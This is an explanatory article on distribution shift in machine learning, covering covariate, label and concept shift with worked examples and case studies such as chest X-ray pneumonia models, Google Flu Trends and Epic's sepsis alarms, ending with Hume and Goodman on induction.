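# Distribution shift in machine learning: when new data differ from training data, and how similarity is measured

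## What does a machine-learning model assume about the future, and how can the assumption fail?

Distribution shift is any difference between the process that produced a model's training data and the process that produces the data on which people later use the model. Statisticians also call it dataset shift. It can occur when a hospital uses a diagnostic model trained on patients at a hospital in another city, or when a bank fits a model to last year's borrowers and applies it to this year's. The mathematical guarantees behind machine learning, and the test scores that developers report, apply only to new data that come from the same process as the training data.

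### Learning from examples

Most of the theory concerns supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that come with the right answer. Each example has an input x, such as a patient's age and blood values, and a label y, such as "ill" or "healthy". A model h is a rule that turns an input into a predicted label.

A loss function assigns a number to each prediction. The simplest one assigns 1 to a wrong answer and 0 to a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. But the loss should reflect how much each mistake harms the user, and some mistakes can do far more harm than others. Seldin (2025), in the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a fire alarm. A false alarm costs 2,000 Danish kroner for the call-out, while a missed fire costs the owner a house worth 3,000,000. Two alarms with the same error rate can therefore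 have very different average losses, and the owner of a house worth 10,000,000 kroner might prefer a different alarm.

The source distribution, P, is the process that produces the training data. It determines how often each combination of input and label occurs. The risk of a model h under P, written R_P(h), is its average loss over everything P can produce. Developers cannot compute this risk because they see only a sample of n examples, but they can compute the average loss on that sample, called the empirical risk. In ordinary training, they choose the model with the lowest empirical risk from a set of candidates called the hypothesis class. This method is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

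A low loss on the training data is, by itself, little evidence that a model will predict well on new data. In another of Seldin's examples, a program has to predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. There are 2n students, the training sample has n of them, and the hypothesis class contains every possible table of answers, so some table fits the sample perfectly. For the other students, at least half of the total, that table's answers are no better than coin flips. Its expected error is therefore at least 25%, although its training error is zero. This is why developers keep a held-out test set, whose examples they use only to score the finished model.

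### What a test score guarantees

A held-out score is still an average over a finite sample, and samples can be lucky. To say how lucky, the theory needs the test examples to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every example is a separate draw from one fixed distribution. Here that distribution is P. The theory also needs the model to be fixed before anyone looks at the test set. For a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality then gives the following: with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the test set,

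|R_P(h) − test error| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

For n = 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(ln 40 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0136, so the test error is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true risk, with 95% confidence. If a model errs on 8% of the test set, this puts its risk under P between about 6.6% and 9.4%.

The formula applies whatever the inputs are, however complicated the model is, and whether or not the model's reasons for its answers make sense. The result depends entirely on the conditions, which can fail in different ways.

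The test scans are not independent if, for example, all 10,000 come from 500 patients with twenty scans each. Such a set holds less information than 10,000 independent scans would, so the margin of 1.4 points is too narrow. The model is not fixed in advance if developers used the test examples to choose it. Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, makes a related point about cross-validation, in which developers split the data into folds and test on each fold a model trained on the rest. The training sets overlap, so the fold scores are not independent experiments, and treating them as such overstates the evidence.

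Selection at least widens the margin by an amount that one can calculate. If a team scores M fixed models on one test set and keeps the best, ln(2/δ) in the formula becomes ln(2M/δ). With a thousand models, the margin grows from 1.4 points to 2.3, which most teams could accept.

No such correction exists for a change of distribution. Let Q be the target distribution, the process that produces the data on which people use the model. These users care about R_Q(h), which does not appear in the inequality. More test examples from P shrink the margin around R_P(h) but do not reduce the uncertainty about R_Q(h). Seldin gives the example of a language model that is trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applied to Twitter. Its accuracy can change dramatically, even though both sources are in English and people can read both.

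### Why some assumption is unavoidable

No theorem can guarantee a model's accuracy under every possible Q. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the standard demonstration, in which a classifier has to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. Under Q, the photographs are the same as under P, in the same proportions, but every cat is now labeled a dog and every dog a cat. A classifier with 3% error under P has 97% error under Q. In general, an error of e becomes 1 − e, so every classifier's average error over the two possible futures (labels unchanged or swapped) is 50%, the same as a coin flip's. Inspecting the new photographs before answering does not help, because they do not differ from the old ones. In *Dataset Shift*, an MIT lecture on medical data, Kellis heads the general task "An Impossible Problem" and gives the same worst case in a hospital,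 where every diagnosis turns into its opposite.

Ruling out a swap of cats and dogs is reasonable, but it requires an assumption about how Q relates to P that no amount of data from P alone can establish. This is a statistical form of Hume's problem of induction. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) states that when analysts have inputs from the target but no labels, as is common, they cannot meaningfully predict the target labels without some assumption about the nature of the shift. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds that a single model can hardly cope with all shifts at once, even if they are limited to reasonable, solvable ones, so analysts have to decide which changes to allow for.

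Suppose a hospital trains a screening model on adults and then uses it on children. A distribution's support is the set of inputs it can produce, and here the target distribution, children, includes inputs outside the support of the source distribution, adults. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, gives the resulting argument as a short proposition. Two target problems can have the same correct answers for every input in the source's support but different correct answers for the children. A learner that sees only source data must return the same model for both problems, so it cannot guarantee a low error on both. Developers who use the model on children anyway assume some continuity, for instance that the disease looks much the same in a child of twelve as in an adult of twenty. That assumption may well be right, but it does not come from the training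 data.

### Three kinds of shift

The usual way to make the problem solvable is to split the distribution into two parts and to suppose that only one of them changes. The probability of an input and a label together factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

P(x, y) = P(y) · P(x | y)

The upper line describes a procedure that first draws a patient with certain measurements and then draws whether a patient with those measurements is ill. The lower line describes one that first draws "ill" or "healthy" and then draws measurements typical of that group. Both procedures produce the same distribution of patients, but they differ in what it seems natural to hold fixed. The three standard kinds of shift follow from that difference.

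**Covariate shift** is a change in the mix of inputs while the relation of label to input stays the same: Q(x) differs from P(x), but Q(y | x) = P(y | x). Consider a screening test that errs on 5% of young people and 20% of old people. In the source population, 80% are young, so the total error is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. If a clinic then uses the test in a district where only 20% are young, the total error rises to 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 20% = 17%, even though the test and the disease have not changed. Testing on 10,000 held-out people from the source population would have given an error estimate of 8%, give or take 1.4 points, which is far below the clinic's 17%.

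Anyone who knew the two error rates and the new age mix could have predicted the 17% without any new diagnoses. The prediction would still assume that the young people in the new district resemble those in the old one in whatever else affects the test, but this is a milder assumption.

**Label shift** is a change in how often each label occurs while the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same, so Q(y) differs from P(y) but Q(x | y) = P(x | y). Leaving age aside, suppose the screening test has a sensitivity (the share of ill people who test positive) of 90% and a specificity (the share of healthy people who test negative) of 90%. The prevalence of the disease, the share of people who have it, then falls from 10% to 1%.

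| Per 1,000 people | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, positive result | 90 | 9 |
| Ill, negative result | 10 | 1 |
| Healthy, positive result | 90 | 99 |
| Healthy, negative result | 810 | 891 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Share of positives that are real | 50% | 8.3% |

**Concept shift** is a change in the relation between input and label, so that Q(y | x) differs from P(y | x). In the column with 10% prevalence, suppose that a medical panel widens the definition of the disease, and 50 of the 810 people who correctly tested negative now count as ill. Their blood values and test results are the same as before, but errors rise from 100 per thousand to 150, and sensitivity falls from 90% to 60%. A clinic that monitored only its patients' measurements would not detect the change. Kellis lists changes in the definition of disease among the possible reasons why the recorded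 onset of diabetes in the United States changed after 2009, alongside real changes in health factors such as obesity rates.

The right assumption for a problem depends partly on whether the inputs cause the label or the label causes the inputs. If the inputs cause the label, as when a person's present health affects their future health, P(y | x) plausibly stays the same when the population changes, so covariate shift is the natural model. When a model diagnoses a disease from symptoms, the label causes the inputs, so *Environment and Distribution Shift* recommends assuming label shift. Under this assumption, the disease may become rarer, but the symptoms among people who have it stay the same.

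The three kinds of shift can overlap. In the label-shift table, a positive result meant a 50% chance of illness before the change and an 8.3% chance after it. P(y | x) has changed, so under the strict definition a label shift is usually a Y|X shift too, even though the disease itself hasn't changed. An exception is when the input determines the label with certainty. Prevalence then doesn't affect P(y | x), and a shift can be both a covariate shift and a label shift.

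Real populations also tend to change in several respects together. Tasche notes the criticism that covariate shift alone, or label shift alone, is too narrow for common tasks, and studies a broader assumption called factorizable joint shift. Under this assumption, the density ratio, which is how many times likelier a given case is under Q than under P, is the product of one factor that depends only on the input and one that depends only on the label. Any such change amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift, as when the disease becomes rarer and then the clinic moves to a district with older residents. In earlier work, Tasche found that under this broader assumption, unlabeled inputs from the target are no longer enough to determine which shift took place.

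All of this assumes that anything that can happen under Q can also happen under P, which Tasche calls a rather strong assumption. When it fails, the usual definition of concept shift is arbitrary, as Chen and Xia (2026) prove in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. To measure concept shift for the children in the earlier example, one would compare Q(y | x) with P(y | x) at a child's measurements. But those measurements never occur under P, so P(y | x) could be given any value there. Chen and Xia instead match inputs from the target with nearby inputs from the source and compare the labels of each pair. This gives a definite number, but it requires a definition of "nearby".

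### One shift, several yardsticks

The last two rows of the label shift table seem to contradict each other. Accuracy did not change. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* shows algebraically that accuracy equals (sensitivity − specificity) × prevalence + specificity. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, prevalence drops out, so the test is 90% accurate in any population and the shift is harmless by this measure.

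Before the shift, a positive result was correct half of the time. Afterwards, it is wrong eleven times out of twelve, so if every positive result leads to a follow-up scan, 99 of every 108 scans go to healthy people.

By another measure, the change is an improvement. The test used to miss ten ill people in every thousand and now misses one. If a missed case does as much harm as a hundred false alarms, the total harm per thousand people, counted in false alarms, has fallen from 10 × 100 + 90 = 1,090 to 1 × 100 + 99 = 199. The same change from P to Q is therefore neutral, severe or welcome depending on the loss. No single number for the distance between P and Q, computed without regard to the loss, could be consistent with all three results.

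Conversely, a positive result becomes more reliable when prevalence rises. *The value of screening in patient populations with high prevalence*, an article on depression screening, considers a test with 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity. At a prevalence of 10%, only 40% of its positives are real, compared with about 83% at a prevalence of 45%. Its accuracy, by the formula above, rises only from 85.5% to 87.3%. The test could be quite useful on a ward for chronic heart disease, even though a clinician would be right to distrust it among the general public.

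These calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay constant, as pure label shift requires. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat them as stable for practical purposes, but notes that they can vary with the population. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites an analysis of 23 meta-analyses, one in three of which showed a statistically significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. Specificity fell by between 0.1% and 0.5% for every percentage point by which prevalence rose. If these figures are percentage points and the larger one applies to the screening test, the drop in prevalence from 10% to 1% would raise specificity from 90% to 94.5%. About 14% of positives would then be real instead of 8.3%, so most would still be false.

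Differences between patients can be bigger. The same article reports that among patients with systolic blood pressure between 100 and 140, a positive exercise test was 17.0 times as likely in people with coronary artery disease as in people without it. Among patients with higher pressure, it was 3.8 times as likely. (For the screening test in the table, the ratio is 9.) If both blood pressure and disease prevalence change among a clinic's patients, label shift alone is the wrong description.

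### Shift over time and between places

Practitioners often speak of drift when the data change over time, and of transfer or generalisation to a new site when a model moves from one place to another. The same scheme describes both, since P and Q may be the past and the future, or two different hospitals. Covariate shift occurs when a town's population ages, and also when a model moves to an older town. An epidemic changes the frequency of a disease between March and April, and the frequency might also differ between regions on either side of a border. Concept shift also occurs both over time and between places. *Environment and Distribution Shift* mentions diagnostic criteria for mental illness, which change over time, and the names of soft drinks, which vary across the United States.

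Some changes don't fit neatly into any of the three kinds. For example, when spammers write messages unlike any earlier spam, the inputs labeled spam change. *Domain Generalization in Machine Learning Models for Wireless Communications* (2023) lists this as a fourth kind, conditional shift, in which P(x | y) changes.

The classification can also depend on which inputs the developers chose to record. For example, a shop's recommendation system may perform well at first but keep offering Santa hats long after Christmas. If the inputs describe only the customer, this is concept shift, because the same customer wants different things in December and February. If the inputs also include the date, the relation between customer, date and purchase may be stable from year to year. In that case only the mix of dates has changed, which is covariate shift. If the training data stopped in December, February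 lies outside their support, and the system has no data on what customers buy then.

Change over time brings two complications. The first is that nobody can collect data from next year to compare with the training data, as someone usually can before a model moves to a new hospital. Q may also keep changing after the model is in use, so the result of a check in January may no longer hold in June. If the change is slow, developers can update the model as they go. The second complication is that a model can cause the shift itself. Seldin gives the example of a program that predicts congestion on a network link from past traffic. If operators use the predictions to reroute traffic away from the link, the congestion does not occur and the predictions turn out to be wrong.

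## Why do models that tested well fail when the data change?

When a model does worse on data from a new distribution, at least four things may have gone wrong. The model may have fitted the true relation only over the range of its training data. It may have relied on a feature that correlates with the label at one hospital but not at another. An unrecorded cause of the outcome may have changed. Or people may have acted on the model's predictions and so changed the data. All four can produce the same fall in accuracy, and in many published cases the evidence does not show which was responsible.

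### A good fit over a limited range

Suppose the true relation is y = x², without any noise, and the training inputs spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1. A developer fits a straight line by least squares. The best slope is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. Both equal 1/12, so the slope is 1. The line also has to pass through the averages, x = 1/2 and y = 1/3, which gives

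ŷ = x − 1/6.

Its mean squared error on [0, 1] is 1/180, or about 0.0056, and even a large held-out sample from that interval would give about the same error.

Now let the inputs move to the interval from 1 to 2. The relation of y to x has not changed, so this is pure covariate shift. At x = 2 the line predicts 1.83, while the true value is 4. The mean squared error over the new interval is

∫₁² (x² − x + 1/6)² dx = 241/180 ≈ 1.34,

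which is 241 times the old one. A developer who had fitted a quadratic, ŷ = a + bx + cx², would have found a = b = 0 and c = 1, with no error on either interval.

A straight line can also fit the curve well on [1, 2]. The best one there is 3x − 13/6, and its error is again 1/180. But the curve gets steeper, so a line fitted on one interval has the wrong slope on another.

Choosing the model with the lower test error on [0, 1] would have given the safer model, the parabola, but only by luck, as a third model shows. A nearest-neighbour model predicts, for each new input, the label of the closest training example. With enough data, its error on [0, 1] is practically zero. But for every input above 1, the closest example is the one at the edge, so the model still predicts 1 at x = 2.

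| Model fitted on [0, 1] | Mean squared error on [0, 1] | Mean squared error on [1, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.0056 | 1.34 |
| Parabola | 0 | 0 |
| Nearest neighbour | about 0 | 2.53 |

The nearest-neighbour model is as accurate as the parabola on [0, 1], but its error on [1, 2] is nearly twice the line's. The parabola does well on [1, 2] only because the true relation happens to remain a parabola beyond 1, and no one could have established that from data on [0, 1].

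A model for pregnancy risk may have failed in this way in Nigeria. Yesil (2026), in *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care*, summarises a study in which researchers trained a model on Asian benchmark data to identify high-risk pregnancies from age, blood pressure, heart rate, blood glucose and body temperature. They measured its AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.964 on data from the original sources and 0.865 on 382 records from three hospitals in southwestern Nigeria. Pure label shift, a change only in how common high-risk pregnancies are, cannot by itself explain the drop, because the AUC compares one positive case with one negative case regardless of how many there are of each.

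The model performed worst on the one-third of women with the highest blood glucose. Among them, its AUC was 0.581, and it flagged two thirds of those who were not at high risk. If few women in the training data had such high values, a local approximation would fail for this group. The model also consisted partly of decision trees, whose predictions, like those of a nearest-neighbour model, stay constant outside the training range. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, held up better.

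Still, this explanation is a guess. The subgroup has about 127 women, and the 95% confidence interval for its AUC runs from 0.43 to 0.73. The AUC would probably be lower within a narrow band of glucose values even without a shift, because the model can no longer benefit from distinguishing high glucose from low. The Nigerian clinics may also have measured glucose differently or used a different cutoff for "high risk". The choice of training data mattered as well. Models trained on one public collection reached 0.920 in Nigeria, while models trained on another reached only 0.816.

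### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not under the target distribution. The usual example is a classifier that tells cows from camels. In most photographs the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand, so a model can score well using only the colour of the ground, but it will then mistake a cow on a beach for a camel.

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York and a network in Indiana. They trained the same kind of neural network on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and tested each version on images it had not seen. The table gives the AUCs.

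| Training images | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both collections has an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, far higher than on either collection's test images alone, because pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%). More than nine in ten positive images therefore came from Mount Sinai, and four in five negative images came from NIH. A rule that ignores the image and ranks patients by hospital alone has an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled set.

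The hospital is also easy to recognise. A second network identified it correctly for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and from Mount Sinai. Technicians place a metal marker in the corner of each image to show left and right, and the markers differ between hospitals, but the network could identify the hospital without them, since most regions of the image were enough on their own.

The pneumonia network could therefore have used the hospital as a shortcut. To test this, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. Overall pneumonia prevalence was always 5%, and only the split between the hospitals varied. With 5% prevalence at both, the AUC was 0.739 on pooled data and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it was 0.899 on pooled data and 0.641 in Indiana. This is strong evidence for the shortcut, because little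 else differed between the training sets. The loss in Indiana is less certain than the gain on pooled data, because the Indiana collection has only 39 images with pneumonia and the confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

Other drops in the table are harder to explain. The network trained at Mount Sinai alone fell from 0.802 to 0.717 at NIH. Because it was trained at one hospital, it cannot have learned to tell the two hospitals apart, but it may have learned to distinguish wards. Portable scans from inpatient wards showed pneumonia more often than those from the emergency department (41.1% against 32.8%), and a network could separate the two groups without error. Mount Sinai's labels also counted an image as positive when the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, so some of the drop may come from a difference in how positive cases were defined. Zech and colleagues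 could not separate these causes.

The network trained on both collections had the highest AUC in Indiana despite its shortcut, so it may well have been the best of the three to use there, even though its test score was badly misleading.

### Why models use shortcuts they do not need

In the X-ray case, ordinary training worked as it should. Under P, the hospital carried information about the label and the images left plenty of doubt, so a network that used both had a lower risk than one that used only the images. This explanation does not work for cows and camels, because the animal's shape is enough to identify it. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied such easy tasks, where a stable feature completely determines the label, a linear rule can use that feature without error, and the shortcut is usually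 but not always right. Linear classifiers trained in the ordinary way still relied on the shortcut, for two separate reasons.

One reason is geometric. If training runs long enough, a linear classifier under the usual losses approaches the max-margin solution. This solution has the smallest sum of squared weights that still gives every cow in the training data a score of at least 1 and every camel a score of at most −1. Suppose the shape feature is positive for cows and negative for camels, and the background feature is +2 for grass and −2 for sand. The least typical cow on grass has a shape value of 1. The few cows on sand in the training data are all easy to recognize by shape, with values of 10 or more. The camel data follow the same pattern with the signs of both features reversed.

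A classifier that uses shape alone needs a weight of 1 on it. A weight of 0.2 on shape and 0.4 on background also works:

least typical cow on grass: 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1

cow on sand: 0.2 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 1.2

The sum of squares is now 0.2 instead of 1, so the max-margin classifier uses the background. If the cow with shape value 1 appears on sand, its score becomes 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and the classifier labels it a camel.

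The example works only if the cows on sand are easy cases. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that this is normal, since a small group is likely to contain fewer hard cases than a large one. In their image data, separating the classes took larger weights as the number of images grew. They observed this pattern but only conjecture about its cause.

The other reason is statistical, and it applies even when there are no hard cases. If every cow has a shape value of 1 and every camel −1, the max-margin classifier ignores the background, but training has to stop before it gets there. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. If 90% of the animals stand on their usual ground, the first step raises the weight of the background in proportion to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Later steps undo this, but by then the loss is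 small and so are the steps. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the influence of the background, relative to that of shape, shrinks only like 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so halving the influence that remains after a thousand steps takes a million steps.

They also looked for the statistical effect in neural networks, where it is harder to prove. They made two copies of each image in a set, one where the shortcut agreed with the label and one where it did not. Then they duplicated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so the geometry stayed the same, but networks trained on this set were still more vulnerable when the shortcut changed.

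Checking each visible feature for a correlation with the label would not catch every such problem. In another experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues, most photographs of cats and dogs had a blue tint and a few had a green one, and the tint was unrelated to the animal. When all the test photographs were green, a network's accuracy fell by 20% or more. The researchers attribute the drop to a correlation between the label and a difference between two colour channels, which nobody would see by looking at the pictures.

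### A cause that nobody recorded

A model that uses only sensible features still depends on causes that are missing from its inputs. Let u be such a cause. The relation that the model learns is an average over its values:

P(y | x) = Σᵤ P(y | x, u) · P(u | x)

If the mix of values of an unobserved variable u changes, P(y | x) changes too, even though P(y | x, u) stays the same. Suppose 60% of people who search the web for flu remedies on their own initiative have the flu, but only 10% of those who search because the search engine suggested it. When suggestions account for 20% of these searches, 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50% of the searchers have the flu. If suggestions later account for 60%, the figure falls to 30%. A model fitted in the earlier period to data on the searches, but not on what prompted them, would then overestimate the share of searchers with the flu by two thirds.

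A change in the data may explain the errors of Google Flu Trends, a service that used Google searches to estimate flu-like illness in the United States. Google built it to predict the reports of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In February 2013, as Lazer and colleagues (2014) recount in *The Parable of Google Flu*, *Nature* reported that the service was predicting more than double the CDC's proportion of doctor visits for flu-like illness. Its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks since August 2011. A simple projection from the CDC's own figures, which arrive about two weeks late, had an average error of 0.311, compared with 0.486 for the service. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232, so the searches did contain useful information.

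Lazer and colleagues consider changes to Google's search engine the most likely cause of Google Flu Trends' errors. Google announced in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was returning possible diagnoses for searches such as "fever" and "cough". Searches for flu treatments, and for ways to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the errors. A media panic about flu in the winter of 2012–13 is the more common explanation, but the errors had begun more than a year earlier. Google never disclosed the model's 45 search terms, however, so the evidence that the search engine changes caused the errors is circumstantial.

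An earlier failure of the same service has a firmer explanation. Google's engineers had picked the search terms from 50 million candidates by how well they matched 1,152 data points. They had to weed out searches about high school basketball, which has the same season as the flu. The model completely missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic because it had relied on winter as a stand-in for flu, and the pandemic did not follow the usual season. Google revised the model that year and stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

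Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, argue that hidden causes are common in real data and show how they can produce the standard kinds of shift. A change in a hidden cause u can produce pure covariate shift if u affects only the inputs, and pure label shift if u affects only the label. If u directly affects both, covariate, label and concept shift can all occur together. P(x, y | u) remains constant, but a developer who has not recorded u cannot use this fact.

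Hidden causes can even reverse the apparent relation between two variables. Suppose patients at one hospital receive 1 or 2 doses of a drug and score 6 or 7, respectively, on a recovery scale. A second hospital treats sicker patients, who receive 4 or 5 doses and score 2 or 3. Within each hospital, patients who get one more dose score one point higher. But a line fitted to all four results falls by 1.1 points per dose, because the inputs omit severity of illness. New patients from the same two hospitals would seem to confirm the line. At a third hospital, which gives 5 doses to patients as mildly ill as those at the first, the line predicts a score of 2.3, while extending the first hospital's pattern suggests 10.

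Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. In a simulation, Reddy and colleagues found it with both ordinary regression and three existing methods designed to withstand distribution shift. Adding summary statistics of each site's inputs, such as their mean and spread, restored the right direction because these statistics carry some information about u.

### Predictions that change the data

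Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave the name performative prediction to cases in which people act on a model's output and so alter the data on which the model will work. Their definition replaces the single target distribution Q with a whole family. For every model θ there is a distribution D(θ), the one that results when people use θ. The performative risk of θ is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

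PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

The model θ affects both the loss and the data distribution, but ordinary training accounts only for its effect on the loss. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest average loss of any model on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data would return the same model.

In Seldin's example of a congested network link, suppose the average delay is 30 milliseconds when nobody makes a forecast. Operators divert more traffic when the forecast delay is higher, so a forecast of θ leads to a delay of 30 − 0.5θ. A model fitted to the old data forecasts 30, and the delay turns out to be 15. After retraining, it forecasts 15, and the delay is 22.5. Further rounds approach 20, where forecast and delay agree. If the operators react twice as strongly, the delay is 30 − θ, and with repeated retraining the forecasts alternate between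 30 and 0 forever. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that, for losses that are smooth and curved enough, repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the distribution responds weakly enough to changes in the model.

When doctors act on a model's predictions, they can make a useful model look inaccurate. Suppose an alarm flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would fall ill without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent half of the cases. Only 20 patients then fall ill, so the share of correct alarms appears to be 20% instead of 40%. A model retrained on these records would underestimate how likely such patients are to fall ill if untreated.

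### Sepsis alarms in American hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital software, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) found an AUC of 0.63 in 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan. The model raised an alarm in 18% of the stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis.

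Karandeep Singh, one of the investigators, pointed to the labels rather than to differences between Michigan's patients and those at the three organisations that had supplied Epic's data. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out scores that came after an intervention. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis.

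Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed how much a model's measured performance depends on when its predictions are made. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital and varied only which of the model's predictions counted. The AUC was 0.87 when they included all predictions up to discharge. It fell to 0.62 when they included only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they included only those made before clinicians had ordered any test or treatment that suggests sepsis.

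These figures all come from the same hospital, so differences between hospitals can't explain them. The model seems to have relied on a shortcut. Its inputs included antibiotics, so much of its apparent accuracy probably came from detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis. Antibiotic use predicts the label well over a whole hospital stay, but this information is missing in the hours when a warning would be useful. Part of the decline may also have occurred because early predictions have fewer laboratory results to draw on.

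*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in external validations of this first model ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. Epic released a second version in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, hospitals train the new model on local data, and its label is a clinical definition of sepsis.

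*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. The old version had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new one between 0.82 and 0.92. We would expect this improvement if poor labels and a shortcut had been the old model's main faults. But Epic changed the labels, the type of model and where the model was trained at the same time, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each change contributed.

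Even after local training, the hospitals needed different alarm thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's threshold. At these settings, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients went on to develop sepsis. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is easier to predict when it begins outside the hospital than when it develops during a stay. Consistent with this, the new model performed worst at Michigan, where 39% of cases began in the emergency department, and best at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where 60% did. But the four health systems differ in many other ways, so this pattern cannot establish that the mix of patients is the cause.

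The alarms may also have influenced the labels. A patient counted as having sepsis in this study only if doctors had ordered a culture and antibiotics. If an alarm prompts a doctor to place those orders, the patient is more likely to be labeled as having sepsis, and the model looks more accurate than it is. In the example of the 100 flagged patients, the bias made the model look less accurate. A large effect is unlikely here, because Wong and colleagues found that the rate of sepsis did not change when the new version was introduced, and the hospitals had already been using alarms from the old one. The alarms could still have changed which patients received the orders without changing the overall rate. The study could not rule this out, because the hospitals depended on the alarms for patient care and could not run both versions silently for comparison.

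## Is there one correct measure of similarity?

A hospital considering a model may want to know how similar its patients are to those in the training data. Two groups of patients can be alike in age but differ in blood pressure, so someone has to decide how much each difference counts. Several arguments from philosophy and mathematics lead to the conclusion that no measure of similarity is right for every task. They do not imply that all measures are equally good for a particular task.

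### Hume and the uniformity of nature

In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), the philosopher David Hume asked why people who have eaten bread expect the next loaf to nourish them. They can see its colour and texture, but not the "secret powers" that make it nourishing. They know from experience only that earlier loaves with that appearance had those powers. To conclude that the next loaf will nourish them, they must also assume that things that look alike will have similar effects.

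Logic cannot prove this assumption, because we can imagine without contradiction something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt. Experience cannot prove it either, because every argument from experience already relies on the assumption "that the future will resemble the past", so the proof would be circular. Hume adds that the secret powers of things may change without any change in their appearance, which machine-learning researchers now call concept shift.

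Hume also noticed that an obvious resemblance may be the wrong one to rely on. He wrote that nothing is more alike than eggs, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same.

### Green and grue

In 1955 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that even if we accept Hume's argument and assume that the future will resemble the past, we still cannot tell which prediction to make. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before 2030, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before 2030. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The rules "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the past equally well, but for an emerald first dug up in 2030, the first rule predicts green and the second predicts blue. A developer who tested both rules on held-out data from before 2030 would find no errors in either.

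Whether the definition of a colour word mentions a date depends on which words people start with, and this weakens the natural complaint that "grue" has a date hidden in it. Suppose that some people grow up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" is the same as "grue" with the two colours exchanged. They would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before 2030, and bleen otherwise", so they could make the same complaint about "green".

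The choice of words even affects whether a shift has happened. If emeralds stay green, English speakers will see no change in 2030. Speakers of the other language will find that the share of newly observed emeralds that are grue falls from 100% to 0%, the largest possible concept shift. If they add the date of observation to the inputs, the same event becomes a covariate shift, as in the Santa hat example.

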